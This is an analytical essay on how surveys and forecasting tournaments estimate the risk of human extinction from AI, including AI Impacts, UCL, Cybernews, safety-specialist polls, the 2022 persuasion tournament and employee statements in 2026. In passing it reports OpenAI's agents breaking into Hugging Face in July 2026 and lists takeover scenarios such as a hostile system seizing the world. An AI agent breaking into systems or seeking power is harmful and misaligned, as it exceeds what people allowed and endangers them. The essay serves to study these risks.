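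About 68 per cent of the same respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI more likely than bad ones, and 48 per cent of those optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad one. In the UCL survey, 87 per cent thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. Many of them may also have believed there was a small chance of catastrophe, since a person can expect AI to go well and still think it could go terribly wrong.

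The two headlines are therefore compatible, though slightly in tension. A researcher might think that misinformation is already doing harm and will certainly do more, and that there is a 5 per cent chance that AI kills everyone. If she ranks her worries by how likely they are, she writes "misinformation". If she multiplies each probability by the number of lives at stake, she writes "extinction", because 5 per cent of eight billion is 400 million expected deaths. Judging by the UCL answers, hardly any researchers rank their worries the second way.

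People may not worry about risks in proportion to their size. Most of us know we will die, but spend more of the day thinking about work. A researcher might also name the harm she sees now, or the one she can do something about. Another explanation, less comfortable for those who cite the 5 per cent, is that many respondents had no view about extinction until they had to give a number on a questionnaire. That would fit the 5 per cent median among those who had barely thought about the subject. Both explanations are probably true of some people, but neither survey shows how many.

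Other answers in the AI Impacts survey suggest that respondents' concern was more than a number typed without much thought. Grace's team summarised Stuart Russell's argument that a highly advanced AI would give people exactly what they ask for, which may not be what they want, and about 54 per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Respondents generally didn't think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, but 70 per cent wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks. These look like the views of people who take the danger seriously but don't put it first, and such people would leave existential risk out of UCL's box.

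O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that policymakers and researchers should work on the risks that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". Their results don't support the advice against studying future risks. If you asked people who live below a dam what worries them most, they would probably mention jobs or crime, and their answers wouldn't help an engineer decide how often to inspect the dam. The survey does show that a government that consulted only people worried about extinction would miss most of what AI researchers worry about.

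### Should a survey treat researchers as forecasters?

O'Donovan and colleagues chose an open question on principle. They think surveys that ask researchers for dates and probabilities hide the uncertainty and diversity that are normal in science. A person who has to put a probability on extinction can't reply that some other risk matters more, or that the question is a bad one. O'Donovan's team prefers surveys in which scientists reflect on their own field, and says that assessments from people with a financial or political stake in a technology deserve scepticism.

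They also rely on the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied the accuracy of nuclear missiles and described a "certainty trough" in how uncertainty varies with distance from a technology. The people who produce the knowledge are highly uncertain, because they know how the tests were done and what went wrong. Those one step away, who use or promote the technology and see only the finished results, are the least uncertain. Outsiders who distrust the whole enterprise are also highly uncertain. If the same pattern holds for AI, researchers will be less sure of themselves than the executives and evangelists who dominate the news.

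O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that their results support this idea, and that the researchers closest to AI are more uncertain about it. This may well be true, but their evidence for it is thin. They show that researchers differ from one another, but people who disagree can each be certain of their own view. On the statement that AGI is inevitable, 51 per cent of respondents agreed and 24 per cent disagreed, so three-quarters took a side on one of the hardest questions in the field. The team also did not survey the people at the bottom of the trough, such as executives and investors, whom it would need for the comparison.

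Respondents who worked in firms named hype as their main worry more often than those in universities, 7 per cent against 4. If people in firms see more of how the products are made, this result does seem to fit MacKenzie's account, in which insiders are less impressed than everyone else. But the firms would also include those that only use AI, whose staff might be a step removed from making it.

Grace could reply that a probability expresses uncertainty, so someone who answers "5 per cent" isn't claiming to know what will happen. In 2023, 64 per cent of her respondents gave some chance to both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome, and her paper describes agreement that the future is open as one of the clearest patterns in the answers. If MacKenzie is right, a survey of insiders should find this uncertainty. His argument also counts against everyone who is confident but one step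 removed from the research, including commentators who are sure that nothing terrible can happen.

Grace's team concedes that the forecasts are unreliable and writes in the paper that its respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting. O'Donovan and colleagues would rightly say that the numbers get quoted without these caveats. But their own figure has also been quoted without its caveats, beginning with the headline on Karanam's article.

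With an open question, the person who sorts the answers imposes the frame, rather than the person who writes the question. For the AI Impacts survey, readers can look up the exact words that respondents saw. Respondents to the UCL survey answered in their own words, and Karanam and her colleagues then decided whether fear of human disempowerment was the same kind of thing as fear of extinction.

People who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment in the open question (5 per cent, against 1 per cent of those who thought it wasn't). They were much less likely to name hype (2 per cent against 10). Much of what the open question measures may therefore be disagreement about whether very powerful AI is coming, which LeCun and Bengio also disagree about.

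### Other lists of researchers

O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey by Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard, which they consider more robust than Grace's. Bao's team wrote to corresponding authors listed on AI papers in Web of Science, a database of academic journals, and received 2,352 answers, a response rate of 8 per cent. The team asked about risks and benefits and used a statistical method to group respondents by the pattern of their answers. It did the same with a sample of the public.

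| Type | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (sees high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists sees both high risks and high benefits. This helps in interpreting UCL's 87 per cent, which combines people who think AI's benefits are greater than its risks with people who think the two are about equal. Many of them are presumably ambivalent in Bao's sense and far from relaxed. Bao's team concluded that surveys should measure attitudes in more detail, including through open questions like the one UCL asked.

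AAAI, the society whose Fellows Etzioni polled, collected 475 answers for a panel on the future of AI research. Some 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 77 per cent would put AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly. The first question was about one method of reaching AGI, so reporting that three-quarters of AI researchers see no danger would repeat Etzioni's mistake. A respondent could doubt that bigger versions of today's systems will produce AGI and still expect somebody to find another way, which may be why half of UCL's respondents thought AGI inevitable.

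Grace's paper also collects the results of earlier surveys. In 2019 a team asked a version of the question about five long-run outcomes to authors from NeurIPS and ICML, the conferences AI Impacts had used in 2016. Of 2,652 people invited, 524 took part, and their median probability for an "extremely bad" outcome was 2 per cent, compared with 5 per cent in every AI Impacts round from 2016 to 2023. In 2022 another team asked researchers in computational linguistics whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 respondents, 36 per cent agreed. The question didn't ask for a probability, and the result is roughly what one would expect if many of the people who answer "5 per cent" in Grace's survey would call a 5 per cent chance plausible.

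### The Cybernews poll and the summer of 2026

All the large samples are old. The UCL answers date from June and July 2024, and the newest AI Impacts answers from that December. Tech Brew pointed out that the UCL team ran its survey before the release of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The respondents also answered before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and before a petition by AI company employees later that month. According to The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*, more than 1,000 of them asked the US government to help slow the most advanced work.

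The Cybernews poll of 103 researchers took place after those events, between 1 and 9 October 2026, and used only prompted questions. According to Playtech, the 63.7 per cent who saw a plausible major risk from self-improving AI were made up of 30.4 per cent who found it very plausible and 33.3 per cent who found it somewhat plausible. Only 7.8 per cent found it not at all plausible. Asked to choose the greatest risk of the next ten years, 37.9 per cent picked deliberate misuse by people, 28.2 per cent picked structural effects such as concentrated power and a disrupted economy, and 20.4 per cent picked misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their designers didn't intend.

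The 63.7 per cent were about 65 people, but only 21 of the 103 called misalignment the greatest risk. At least 44 people therefore took the danger seriously but ranked something else above it, unless some of them were thinking of a self-improving system in the wrong hands. The same difference between taking a risk seriously and ranking it first separates the AI Impacts and UCL headlines, and here it appears within one small group.

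The difference between Cybernews's 20.4 per cent and UCL's 12 per cent does not show that worry about uncontrolled AI has grown since 2024, because Cybernews respondents chose from a short list that included misalignment, while UCL's wrote their answers in an empty box. Prompting raised the figure for misinformation from 9 to 77 per cent among UCL's own respondents, so it could easily account for the whole difference.

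Of the Cybernews respondents, 39.2 per cent wanted to slow development of the most advanced AI and another 15.7 per cent wanted to suspend it for a time. Sandle (2026), apparently describing the same poll, wrote in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that unease is no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners. That was already true in 2023, when 35 per cent of AI Impacts respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. It is less clear whether a majority now wants a slowdown. Even if Cybernews had picked its 103 researchers at random, which Playtech's account doesn't suggest, the true share wanting a slowdown or suspension could be between about 45 and 65 per cent.

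To learn whether the events of 2026 changed researchers' minds, somebody would have to ask people from the same list an old question again, in the same words. The UCL team is well placed to do this because its list still contains 65,710 authors it has never written to.

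## Safety specialists and trained forecasters as rival experts

The AI Impacts and UCL surveys asked people who publish on AI, which makes sense only if an expert on AI is also an expert on AI risk. Someone who designs nuclear reactors knows how a core melts down, but someone who studies a country's government is better placed to judge whether it will use its reactors to make bombs. The chance that AI causes extinction likewise depends partly on how the technology works and partly on how companies and states behave while they develop it. A computer vision specialist may have thought no more about the second part than a well-read lawyer has.

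Safety specialists, who work to reduce large-scale risks from advanced AI, have spent the most time on the question. Superforecasters mostly know less about AI but have a record of predicting events unusually well. The two groups disagree widely. In the surveys below, the typical safety specialist puts the risk of an existential catastrophe between 10 and 30 per cent, while the typical superforecaster in a 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction from AI below 0.5 per cent.

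### Three surveys of safety specialists

In August 2020, Clarke, ac and jonasschuett sent the earliest of these surveys to 135 researchers, most of them at about a dozen organisations that work on AI safety and governance (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and similar places. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, polled attendees and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to publication.

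| Survey | Invited | Answered | What respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues, 2020 | 135 | 75 (56%) | Existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by handling AI differently | 10% | 23% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | about 117 | 44 (38%) | A drastically worse future because of too little technical safety research | 20% | 30% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | about 117 | 44 (38%) | A drastically worse future because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended | 30% | 40% |
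| Summit, 2026 | attendees | 59 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

These response rates are far higher than the 10 or 15 per cent that AI Impacts gets, so non-response is a smaller problem here. The questions themselves are a bigger problem. Bensinger asked about a future whose overall value is "drastically less than it could have been", which includes worlds where nobody dies. He would have counted the loss of 10 per cent of humanity's long-run potential, whereas others use "existential catastrophe" only for losing most of it. The summit question didn't mention AI. One attendee wrote that most of their probability came from effects such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation, so the 25 per cent is not purely an estimate of AI risk, although people often quote it as one.

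Bensinger's median was two or three times the one from the year before, most likely because of differences in who responded and how the question was asked, rather than a change of opinion. Of the respondents who named their employer, 5 out of 27 worked at MIRI, compared with 1 out of 43 in the 2020 survey. On his question about AI systems not doing what people intended, the median was 70 per cent among MIRI staff and 26 per cent among those who named another employer. Bensinger also let respondents write in a probability, whereas the 2020 survey gave them a list that started with the lowest figures and had fourteen options below 10 per cent but only two above 90.

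Insiders can misjudge opinion in their own field. Bensinger had predicted that at least 80 per cent of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10 per cent probability to a claim much like the first question in his survey. Of the 19 respondents in that group, 11 (58 per cent) did. He published the failed prediction along with the results.

There is no list of safety specialists to sample from, and a small change in who takes part can change the results a lot. *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture of AI risk?* reports interviews with 17 specialists, chosen partly for variety of opinion and partly because they were easy to track down. Nobody from MIRI was available. One critic objected that the group over-represented staff of AI companies and people close to Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder, who he thought tend to be more optimistic.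 Another reader doubted that "representative" means anything here. A sample could represent everyone who has ever worked on AI safety, or weight people by their influence or by how much the organiser respects their views, and these would give different results.

One critic made a similar complaint about the summit. He said the organisers invited people partly because they agreed with a cluster of ideas, had them read memos by the main proponents of those ideas, polled them, and then reported that leaders in the field agree. He guessed that the invitees represented about 30 per cent of thinking on the subject. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered the poll before reading the memos and had considered the questions long before. The organisers also warned that their sample leans towards people who had already decided that these risks deserve attention, as any sample of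 safety specialists will.

### Field's survey: does knowledge bring concern?

If people grow more worried as they learn the arguments, the specialists' high estimates deserve extra weight. Severin Field looked for this pattern among AI experts in general in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and received 111 answers. The list also included about 100 doctoral students, some 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that paid for the work. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Only about ten were safety researchers.

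He asked how well they knew four ideas from the safety literature:

| Concept | Meaning | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it fairly well or well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI systems reliably pursue human values | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Keeping control of AI systems more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | Systems with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as self-preservation | 63% | 21% |
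| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI should aim for what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

The abstract wrongly describes the 21 per cent as the share who had "heard of" instrumental convergence. That figure covers only people who claimed to know it fairly well or better. Another 16 per cent knew it a little, and some of the remaining 63 per cent had heard the term without knowing what it meant.

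Field also asked respondents how much they agreed with nine statements about AI. Those who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that we can always just turn off AI systems that behave badly (a correlation of −0.30) or that catastrophic risks are overstated (−0.23). He concludes that unfamiliarity "strongly correlated" with lower concern. But −0.30 was the strongest correlation between familiarity with any concept and any of the five key beliefs, and it accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation in people's answers. Familiarity had almost no correlation (0.09 at most) with agreement that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. About 77 per cent of the sample agreed with that statement, including many who had never heard of the concepts.

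The ten safety researchers may account for much of the remaining correlation. They know the vocabulary from their work, and on the five-point scale they rated "catastrophic risks are overstated" 1.7 points lower than the academics did. If they also scored about two points higher on familiarity, including them would by itself produce a correlation of roughly −0.2 across the whole sample, even if familiarity made no difference to anybody else. Calculating the correlation for the academics alone would test this, but the paper doesn't report it.

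Even where the link between familiarity and concern is real, it may exist because worried people seek out the arguments, since few others would choose to read about topics such as coherent extrapolated volition. Field favours a different explanation, that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the literature rather than disagreement with it.

Selection could also lead specialists to largely agree even when the arguments persuade few people. Suppose that 1,000 researchers study the case for AI risk and 200 find it convincing. Half of the 200 go on to work in AI safety, along with 2 per cent of the other 800. The field then has 116 specialists, of whom 100 (86 per cent) are convinced, although only one in five of those who studied the case found it convincing. A survey of the specialists would miss 784 of the 800 unconvinced researchers. The specialists could still be right, but their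 agreement is weak evidence of how persuasive the arguments are to an informed person.

Field also ran a small experiment in which he randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts: a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy about the dangers of new technologies, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a *WIRED* article that didn't mention extinction. Respondents rated the statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the alarming texts raised concern only slightly more than the *WIRED* article. Only 87 people completed the experiment, about 22 per text, so it could have detected only a large effect. Reading for less than five minutes is also a weak test of what years of study might do.

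Better data would follow the same people over time. A university that requires every computer science student to take a course on AI safety could ask them for their estimates of AI risk before the course, after it and a year later. Because the course is compulsory, worried students couldn't select themselves into it. If the estimates rose and stayed up, knowledge would be producing the concern. Surveys should also seek out people who studied the arguments carefully and then moved on to other work. AI Impacts respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents, which is equally consistent with a modest effect of knowledge and with selection.

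### Goldman's tests and independent agreement

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree about a subject she can't assess herself. He suggested five kinds of evidence: the arguments each side gives and how well it answers the other's, how many other experts agree with each side, what people qualified to judge expertise say about the experts (credentials, for example), the experts' interests and biases, and their past records.

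None of the groups does well on every test of expertise. No university or professional body certifies expertise in AI extinction. Safety specialists would have less work if the danger turned out to be imaginary, as would AI researchers if governments decided it was too great. Superforecasters seem to have less at stake, and they are the only group chosen for their forecasting record. A layperson may be able to tell who responds to objections and who avoids them, but Goldman recognised that this can reflect debating skill instead of knowledge.

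His most useful point here is that a second expert who agrees with the first adds evidence only if she would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. Suppose a layperson thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each expert is right 80 per cent of the time. After one expert endorses the claim, the layperson should be 80 per cent confident in it. If a second expert independently agrees, that should rise to 94 per cent. If the second expert simply repeats whatever the first says, it should stay at 80 per cent, however many others do the same. If the second expert copies the first expert half the time and thinks for herself otherwise, it should be about 86 per cent.

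Safety specialists' views are probably closer to half-copied than to fully independent. The specialists work at a small number of organisations, read many of the same authors and often depend on the same funders. Clarke and colleagues said they ran their survey partly because top researchers' views influence the wider safety community. One respondent to an earlier poll of the field thought that people with less expertise tend to defer to what they take to be the expert consensus. So the opinions of 75 specialists provide much less than 75 times as much evidence as the opinion of one.

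The specialists agree more about the danger than about how it would come about. Clarke and colleagues asked them to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other". The scenarios included a single hostile system taking over the world, many systems that seek influence and then turn on us, a war that AI makes worse, and deliberate misuse. The median for each of the five was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and the median for "other" was 20 per cent. But individual answers varied widely, and every scenario was given 70 per cent or more by at least one respondent. Respondents also had low confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

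We can read this disagreement in two ways. The respondents may have reached the same conclusion through different arguments, in which case the failure of one doesn't weaken the others. Or they may be keeping the conclusion while their arguments for it change. Since entering the field, 69 per cent of the respondents had become less confident in the best-known scenario, Bostrom's single hostile superintelligence. Clarke and colleagues point out that these people may have come to think that some other disaster would happen first. To tell the two readings apart, we would need to know whether their total estimate of the risk fell along with their confidence in that scenario, and the published results don't show this.

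The 241 language models are an extreme case of agreement without independence, because they probably echo published polls. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* found that their answers were one-fifth as spread out as those of the AI researchers who answered the same question, and that 18 per cent of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Newer models agreed even more closely. More expensive models gave higher estimates. Averaging what people have written wouldn't obviously produce that pattern, but price is only a rough guide to capability.

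### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats estimated risks to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the estimates for all causes together, and Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* gives those for AI, quoted from *The Economist*. In these estimates, a catastrophe means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

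| Median estimate for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts in the relevant field |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, a wider gap in percentage points than for any other threat. Participants argued for four months and could earn money for persuading others, but few changed their minds. They blamed the format as well as stubbornness. They argued in written comments under anonymous usernames, waited a week or more for replies, and often found each other's notes too hasty to follow. One had wanted to set up calls to work out where they disagreed.

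The experts were an unusual group. About 42 per cent of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Around half of the experts dropped out, as did a fifth of the superforecasters. One reader suggested that an academic who agrees to spend months debating human extinction with strangers is probably more open to strange conclusions than her colleagues are. If so, the 3 per cent estimate is higher than AI experts in general would have given.

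People who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons. We wouldn't expect expertise in AI to affect views about nuclear war in the same way. Part of the gap between the two groups may therefore come from how fragile their members already thought the world was. Superforecasters also aren't fully independent of each other. They share a method that starts from how often something has happened before, and human extinction has never happened.

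In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute followed up with 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the two groups' forecasts were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of harms. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30 per cent, and the concerned group 40 per cent, to AI causing extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. So at least some of the people who dismiss extinction by 2100 still expect AI to cause harm, but more slowly or in a milder form.

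### The "1 in X" experiment

The institute also asked members of the public to estimate the chance of human extinction. One group answered in percentages, and their median was 5 per cent. Another group filled in the blank in "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events, and their median was 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. Since both the format and the examples differed, we can't tell how much each contributed. As in the AI Impacts survey, people may favour whole numbers when answering in percentages and think of lotteries when answering in odds.

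An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team. He expected the tournament's own participants to be less vulnerable, because most of the experts had already thought through their views and superforecasters are used to handling small probabilities. This seems right, but the effect could be far smaller among them and still matter. If the odds format had cut the superforecasters' estimates a thousandfold and the AI experts' ten-thousandfold, the experts' figure for AI extinction would be about 1 in 330,000, lower than the superforecasters' figure of about 1 in 260,000.

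Nobody tested the participants in this way, so this only shows how much room the uncertainty leaves. It casts most doubt on estimates from people who first thought about extinction when they saw the question, a description that fits many AI researchers better than safety specialists. The experiment is therefore one reason to take the specialists' numbers more seriously as statements of what they believe, regardless of any selection effects.

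### What short-term accuracy tells us

The tournament included 172 questions with a range of deadlines, partly to learn whether skill at questions that resolve within about two years carries over to questions about 2100. By 2025, 38 had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts working within their own fields were about equally accurate. Both did much better than the public, but individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend.

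Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the result that occurred.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
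| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The AI experts were right about AI, but that may not make them more likely to be right about extinction. Experts also expected more from climate technology than superforecasters did, and there their forecasts were less accurate. In the institute's example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost 7.50 dollars a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted 4.50 and experts 3.50. Experts may generally expect their own field to move quickly, so they could have been right about AI because it did move quickly rather than through better insight.

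Across all the resolved questions, participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. The most accurate quarter were not clearly more or less worried than the least accurate. This removes an argument that sceptics of AI risk often use, that the people with the best judgement have looked at the matter and found little to fear, but it doesn't give the worried side an argument either. A comment under the institute's announcement noted that some groups with outstanding forecasting records, such as the Samotsvety team, give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that he had only a handful of cases and might have noticed them because he agreed with them.

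Humanity's survival won't settle the dispute soon either. If each group's risk of AI extinction is spread evenly over the years from 2022 to 2100, the experts' 3 per cent implies about a 0.3 per cent chance by 2030, and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent implies about 0.04 per cent. Both groups would then be almost certain that we will survive until 2030, so our survival would hardly favour one over the other. The intermediate questions are more promising. Superforecasters gave only a 1 per cent chance that Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists, while experts gave 9 per cent. If he does say so, that would count heavily against the superforecasters' picture of AI, though a world with AGI could still turn out to be safe.

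### The expert panel of 2026

The tournament took place before ChatGPT's release. The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly. Its experts include computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, so the panel doesn't depend on a single definition of expertise. Superforecasters and members of the public also take part.

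Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. Respondents answered for a world in which AI progresses slowly until 2030, and is merely a capable assistant, and for one in which it progresses rapidly and can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert said:

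| Progress in AI by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute sums this up as "a roughly 5x increase" in the risk, which fits the last two columns, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. The wording of the event also varies, from a catastrophe "directly caused by AI" in the introduction to an "AI-related" one in the results. A nuclear war that began when a general trusted a faulty AI warning system would be AI-related, but many people wouldn't say that AI directly caused it. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of faster progress, because someone who imagines rapid progress may also imagine reckless competition and weak governments. The institute says only that the scenarios let it "partially identify" the added risk.

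Each of these figures assumes a scenario, so none is a forecast of what will happen. Still, even the rapid-progress estimate for 2100 is slightly below the 12 per cent that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022, although AI has since advanced faster than they expected. This doesn't show that anyone has become less worried, because different people answered and the tournament had recruited heavily from effective altruism. It does suggest that, at least for a world with very capable AI, an estimate of around one in ten doesn't depend entirely on asking members of that movement.

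Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts about smaller disasters. The median superforecaster gave a 70 per cent chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does 100 billion dollars of damage, and the median expert gave 62 per cent. So the two groups disagree about whether bad events would grow into the deaths of a large share of humanity, but superforecasters aren't generally less worried about AI. Everyone answered before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so the next wave that repeats these questions may show whether such incidents change forecasters' minds.

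### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines experts as people with "substantial knowledge, professional experience, or research contributions" relating to harms from AI. To qualify, they needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to work on AI governance and risk. The team invited 826 people directly or through referrals, of whom 163 took part, and recruited others through a public form on which they could nominate themselves. The paper notes that people who nominated themselves may be more worried than other experts, and that its panel consists of risk specialists without a record of accurate forecasting.

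The study used the Delphi method over three rounds, from September to November 2025. Experts answered, saw each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and then answered again. This helps remove disagreements that come from misreading a definition. But by Goldman's test, agreement reached after people see each other's answers is weaker evidence than the same agreement reached separately.

The Delphi study's experts gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations carry on as usual, and about 12 per cent if they take practical precautions. That is far higher than the forecasting panel's 1 per cent by 2030, even though the panel's figure assumes rapid progress. Most of the difference comes from how the two define "catastrophe". The Delphi study counts a million deaths, a loss of 100 billion dollars, or damage of comparable scale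 to things like democracy and privacy, whereas the forecasting panel requires more than 800 million deaths. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Americans reported nearly 21 billion dollars in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and five years at that rate would exceed the Delphi study's financial threshold. AI accounts for only part of those losses, but an expert who added up damage in this way could give a high probability without expecting anything that most readers would call a catastrophe.

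## What employees of AI companies are said to believe

Few respondents to these surveys work at the companies that train the most advanced AI systems, so outsiders depend mostly on employees who describe their colleagues' opinions. Jacob Coxon gave the best-known description on 8 September 2026, when he resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he hears them express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

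### Some, many or most

Coxon didn't say how many of the people building AI believe this, and the grammar of his sentence leaves it open. "Mosquitoes carry malaria" is true although most mosquitoes don't, but "Swedes speak Swedish" would be false if only a tenth of them did. A reader can take Coxon to mean that some people who build AI hold the belief, that many do, or that it is the normal view among them. One sincere employee is enough to show that some do. To show that many do, somebody has to count the believers, and to show that the view is normal, they also have to count the employees who don't share it.

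The word "could" adds a second ambiguity because people can agree with the claim whether they think the chance is tiny or large, as with the 2023 statement on extinction risk. "The people building AI" is also vague, since the companies employ lawyers and salespeople as well as the researchers who train the models.

### The colleagues who agreed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade.

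Reporters changed this figure in both directions. Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’* gave it as "under 10%". The Los Angeles Times attributed it to Anthropic safety researchers generally and shortened the period to "this decade". Hubinger's period runs to about 2036, whereas Coxon's ends around 2030. If a 10 per cent risk is spread evenly over ten years, only about 4 percentage points fall before the end of 2030. Hubinger also wrote that the risk from present models is low, and Anthropic pointed to that post when CNN asked for comment.

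Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected posts by nine people and introduced them as experts warning that AI could kill us all very soon. The table shows what six current and former employees wrote in the days after Coxon's resignation.

| Person | Position | What they wrote about colleagues or themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Leads alignment science, Anthropic | "We" believe AI could kill all humans |
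| Samuel Marks | Leads scalable oversight, Anthropic | AI developers believe it could cause extinction or something similarly bad, and senior staff are generally more concerned |
| Alex Turner | Left Google DeepMind in June 2026 | "Many researchers" believe they are building something that could kill everyone |
| Anna Wang | Technical staff, Anthropic; formerly Google DeepMind | "This is a common sentiment amongst my peers" |
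| Drake Thomas | Technical staff, Anthropic | He would give up his equity for a 1 per cent better chance of survival, and expects a great many colleagues would too |
| Jason Wolfe | Technical staff, OpenAI | He doesn't know his own probability of "literal extinction", but thinks humanity will need luck |

Two of these posts support Coxon less directly than they seem to. Wang was replying to the first post of Coxon's thread, in which he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He made the claim about colleagues' beliefs in a later post. The "common sentiment" Wang reported could therefore be that the companies are reckless, though her peers may well fear extinction too. Wolfe declined to give a probability of extinction, but Zeteo still counted him among the nine. Jonathan Richard Schwarz, another former Google DeepMind researcher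 whom Common Dreams quoted alongside them, said he left because of the power the laboratories concentrate.

### What each of them could know

Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, with only four months at Anthropic. He wasn't on a safety team, so the colleagues he talked to were probably not mainly safety specialists, which makes his testimony more useful as evidence about ordinary researchers. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, similarly thought Coxon could speak to what is common, though "presumably not universal", thinking at the companies (*No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, 2026).

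Hubinger, Marks and Turner all worked on AI safety. They probably know their teams' views well, but people join such teams partly because they worry about AI. The typical safety specialist puts the risk of an existential catastrophe between 10 and 30 per cent, so Hubinger's figure is ordinary for his specialism and is weak evidence of what the people who write the training code believe.

Marks also claimed that more senior employees are generally more concerned. This implies that junior staff, who usually outnumber senior staff, are less worried than the people journalists quote. Senior people may be more concerned because they see more of the unreleased models and the companies' plans. They may also have joined earlier, when a company was small and mostly attracted people who already thought AI would be enormously powerful. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, so the most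 senior people at Anthropic would be among the most worried even if nobody had learned anything frightening since.

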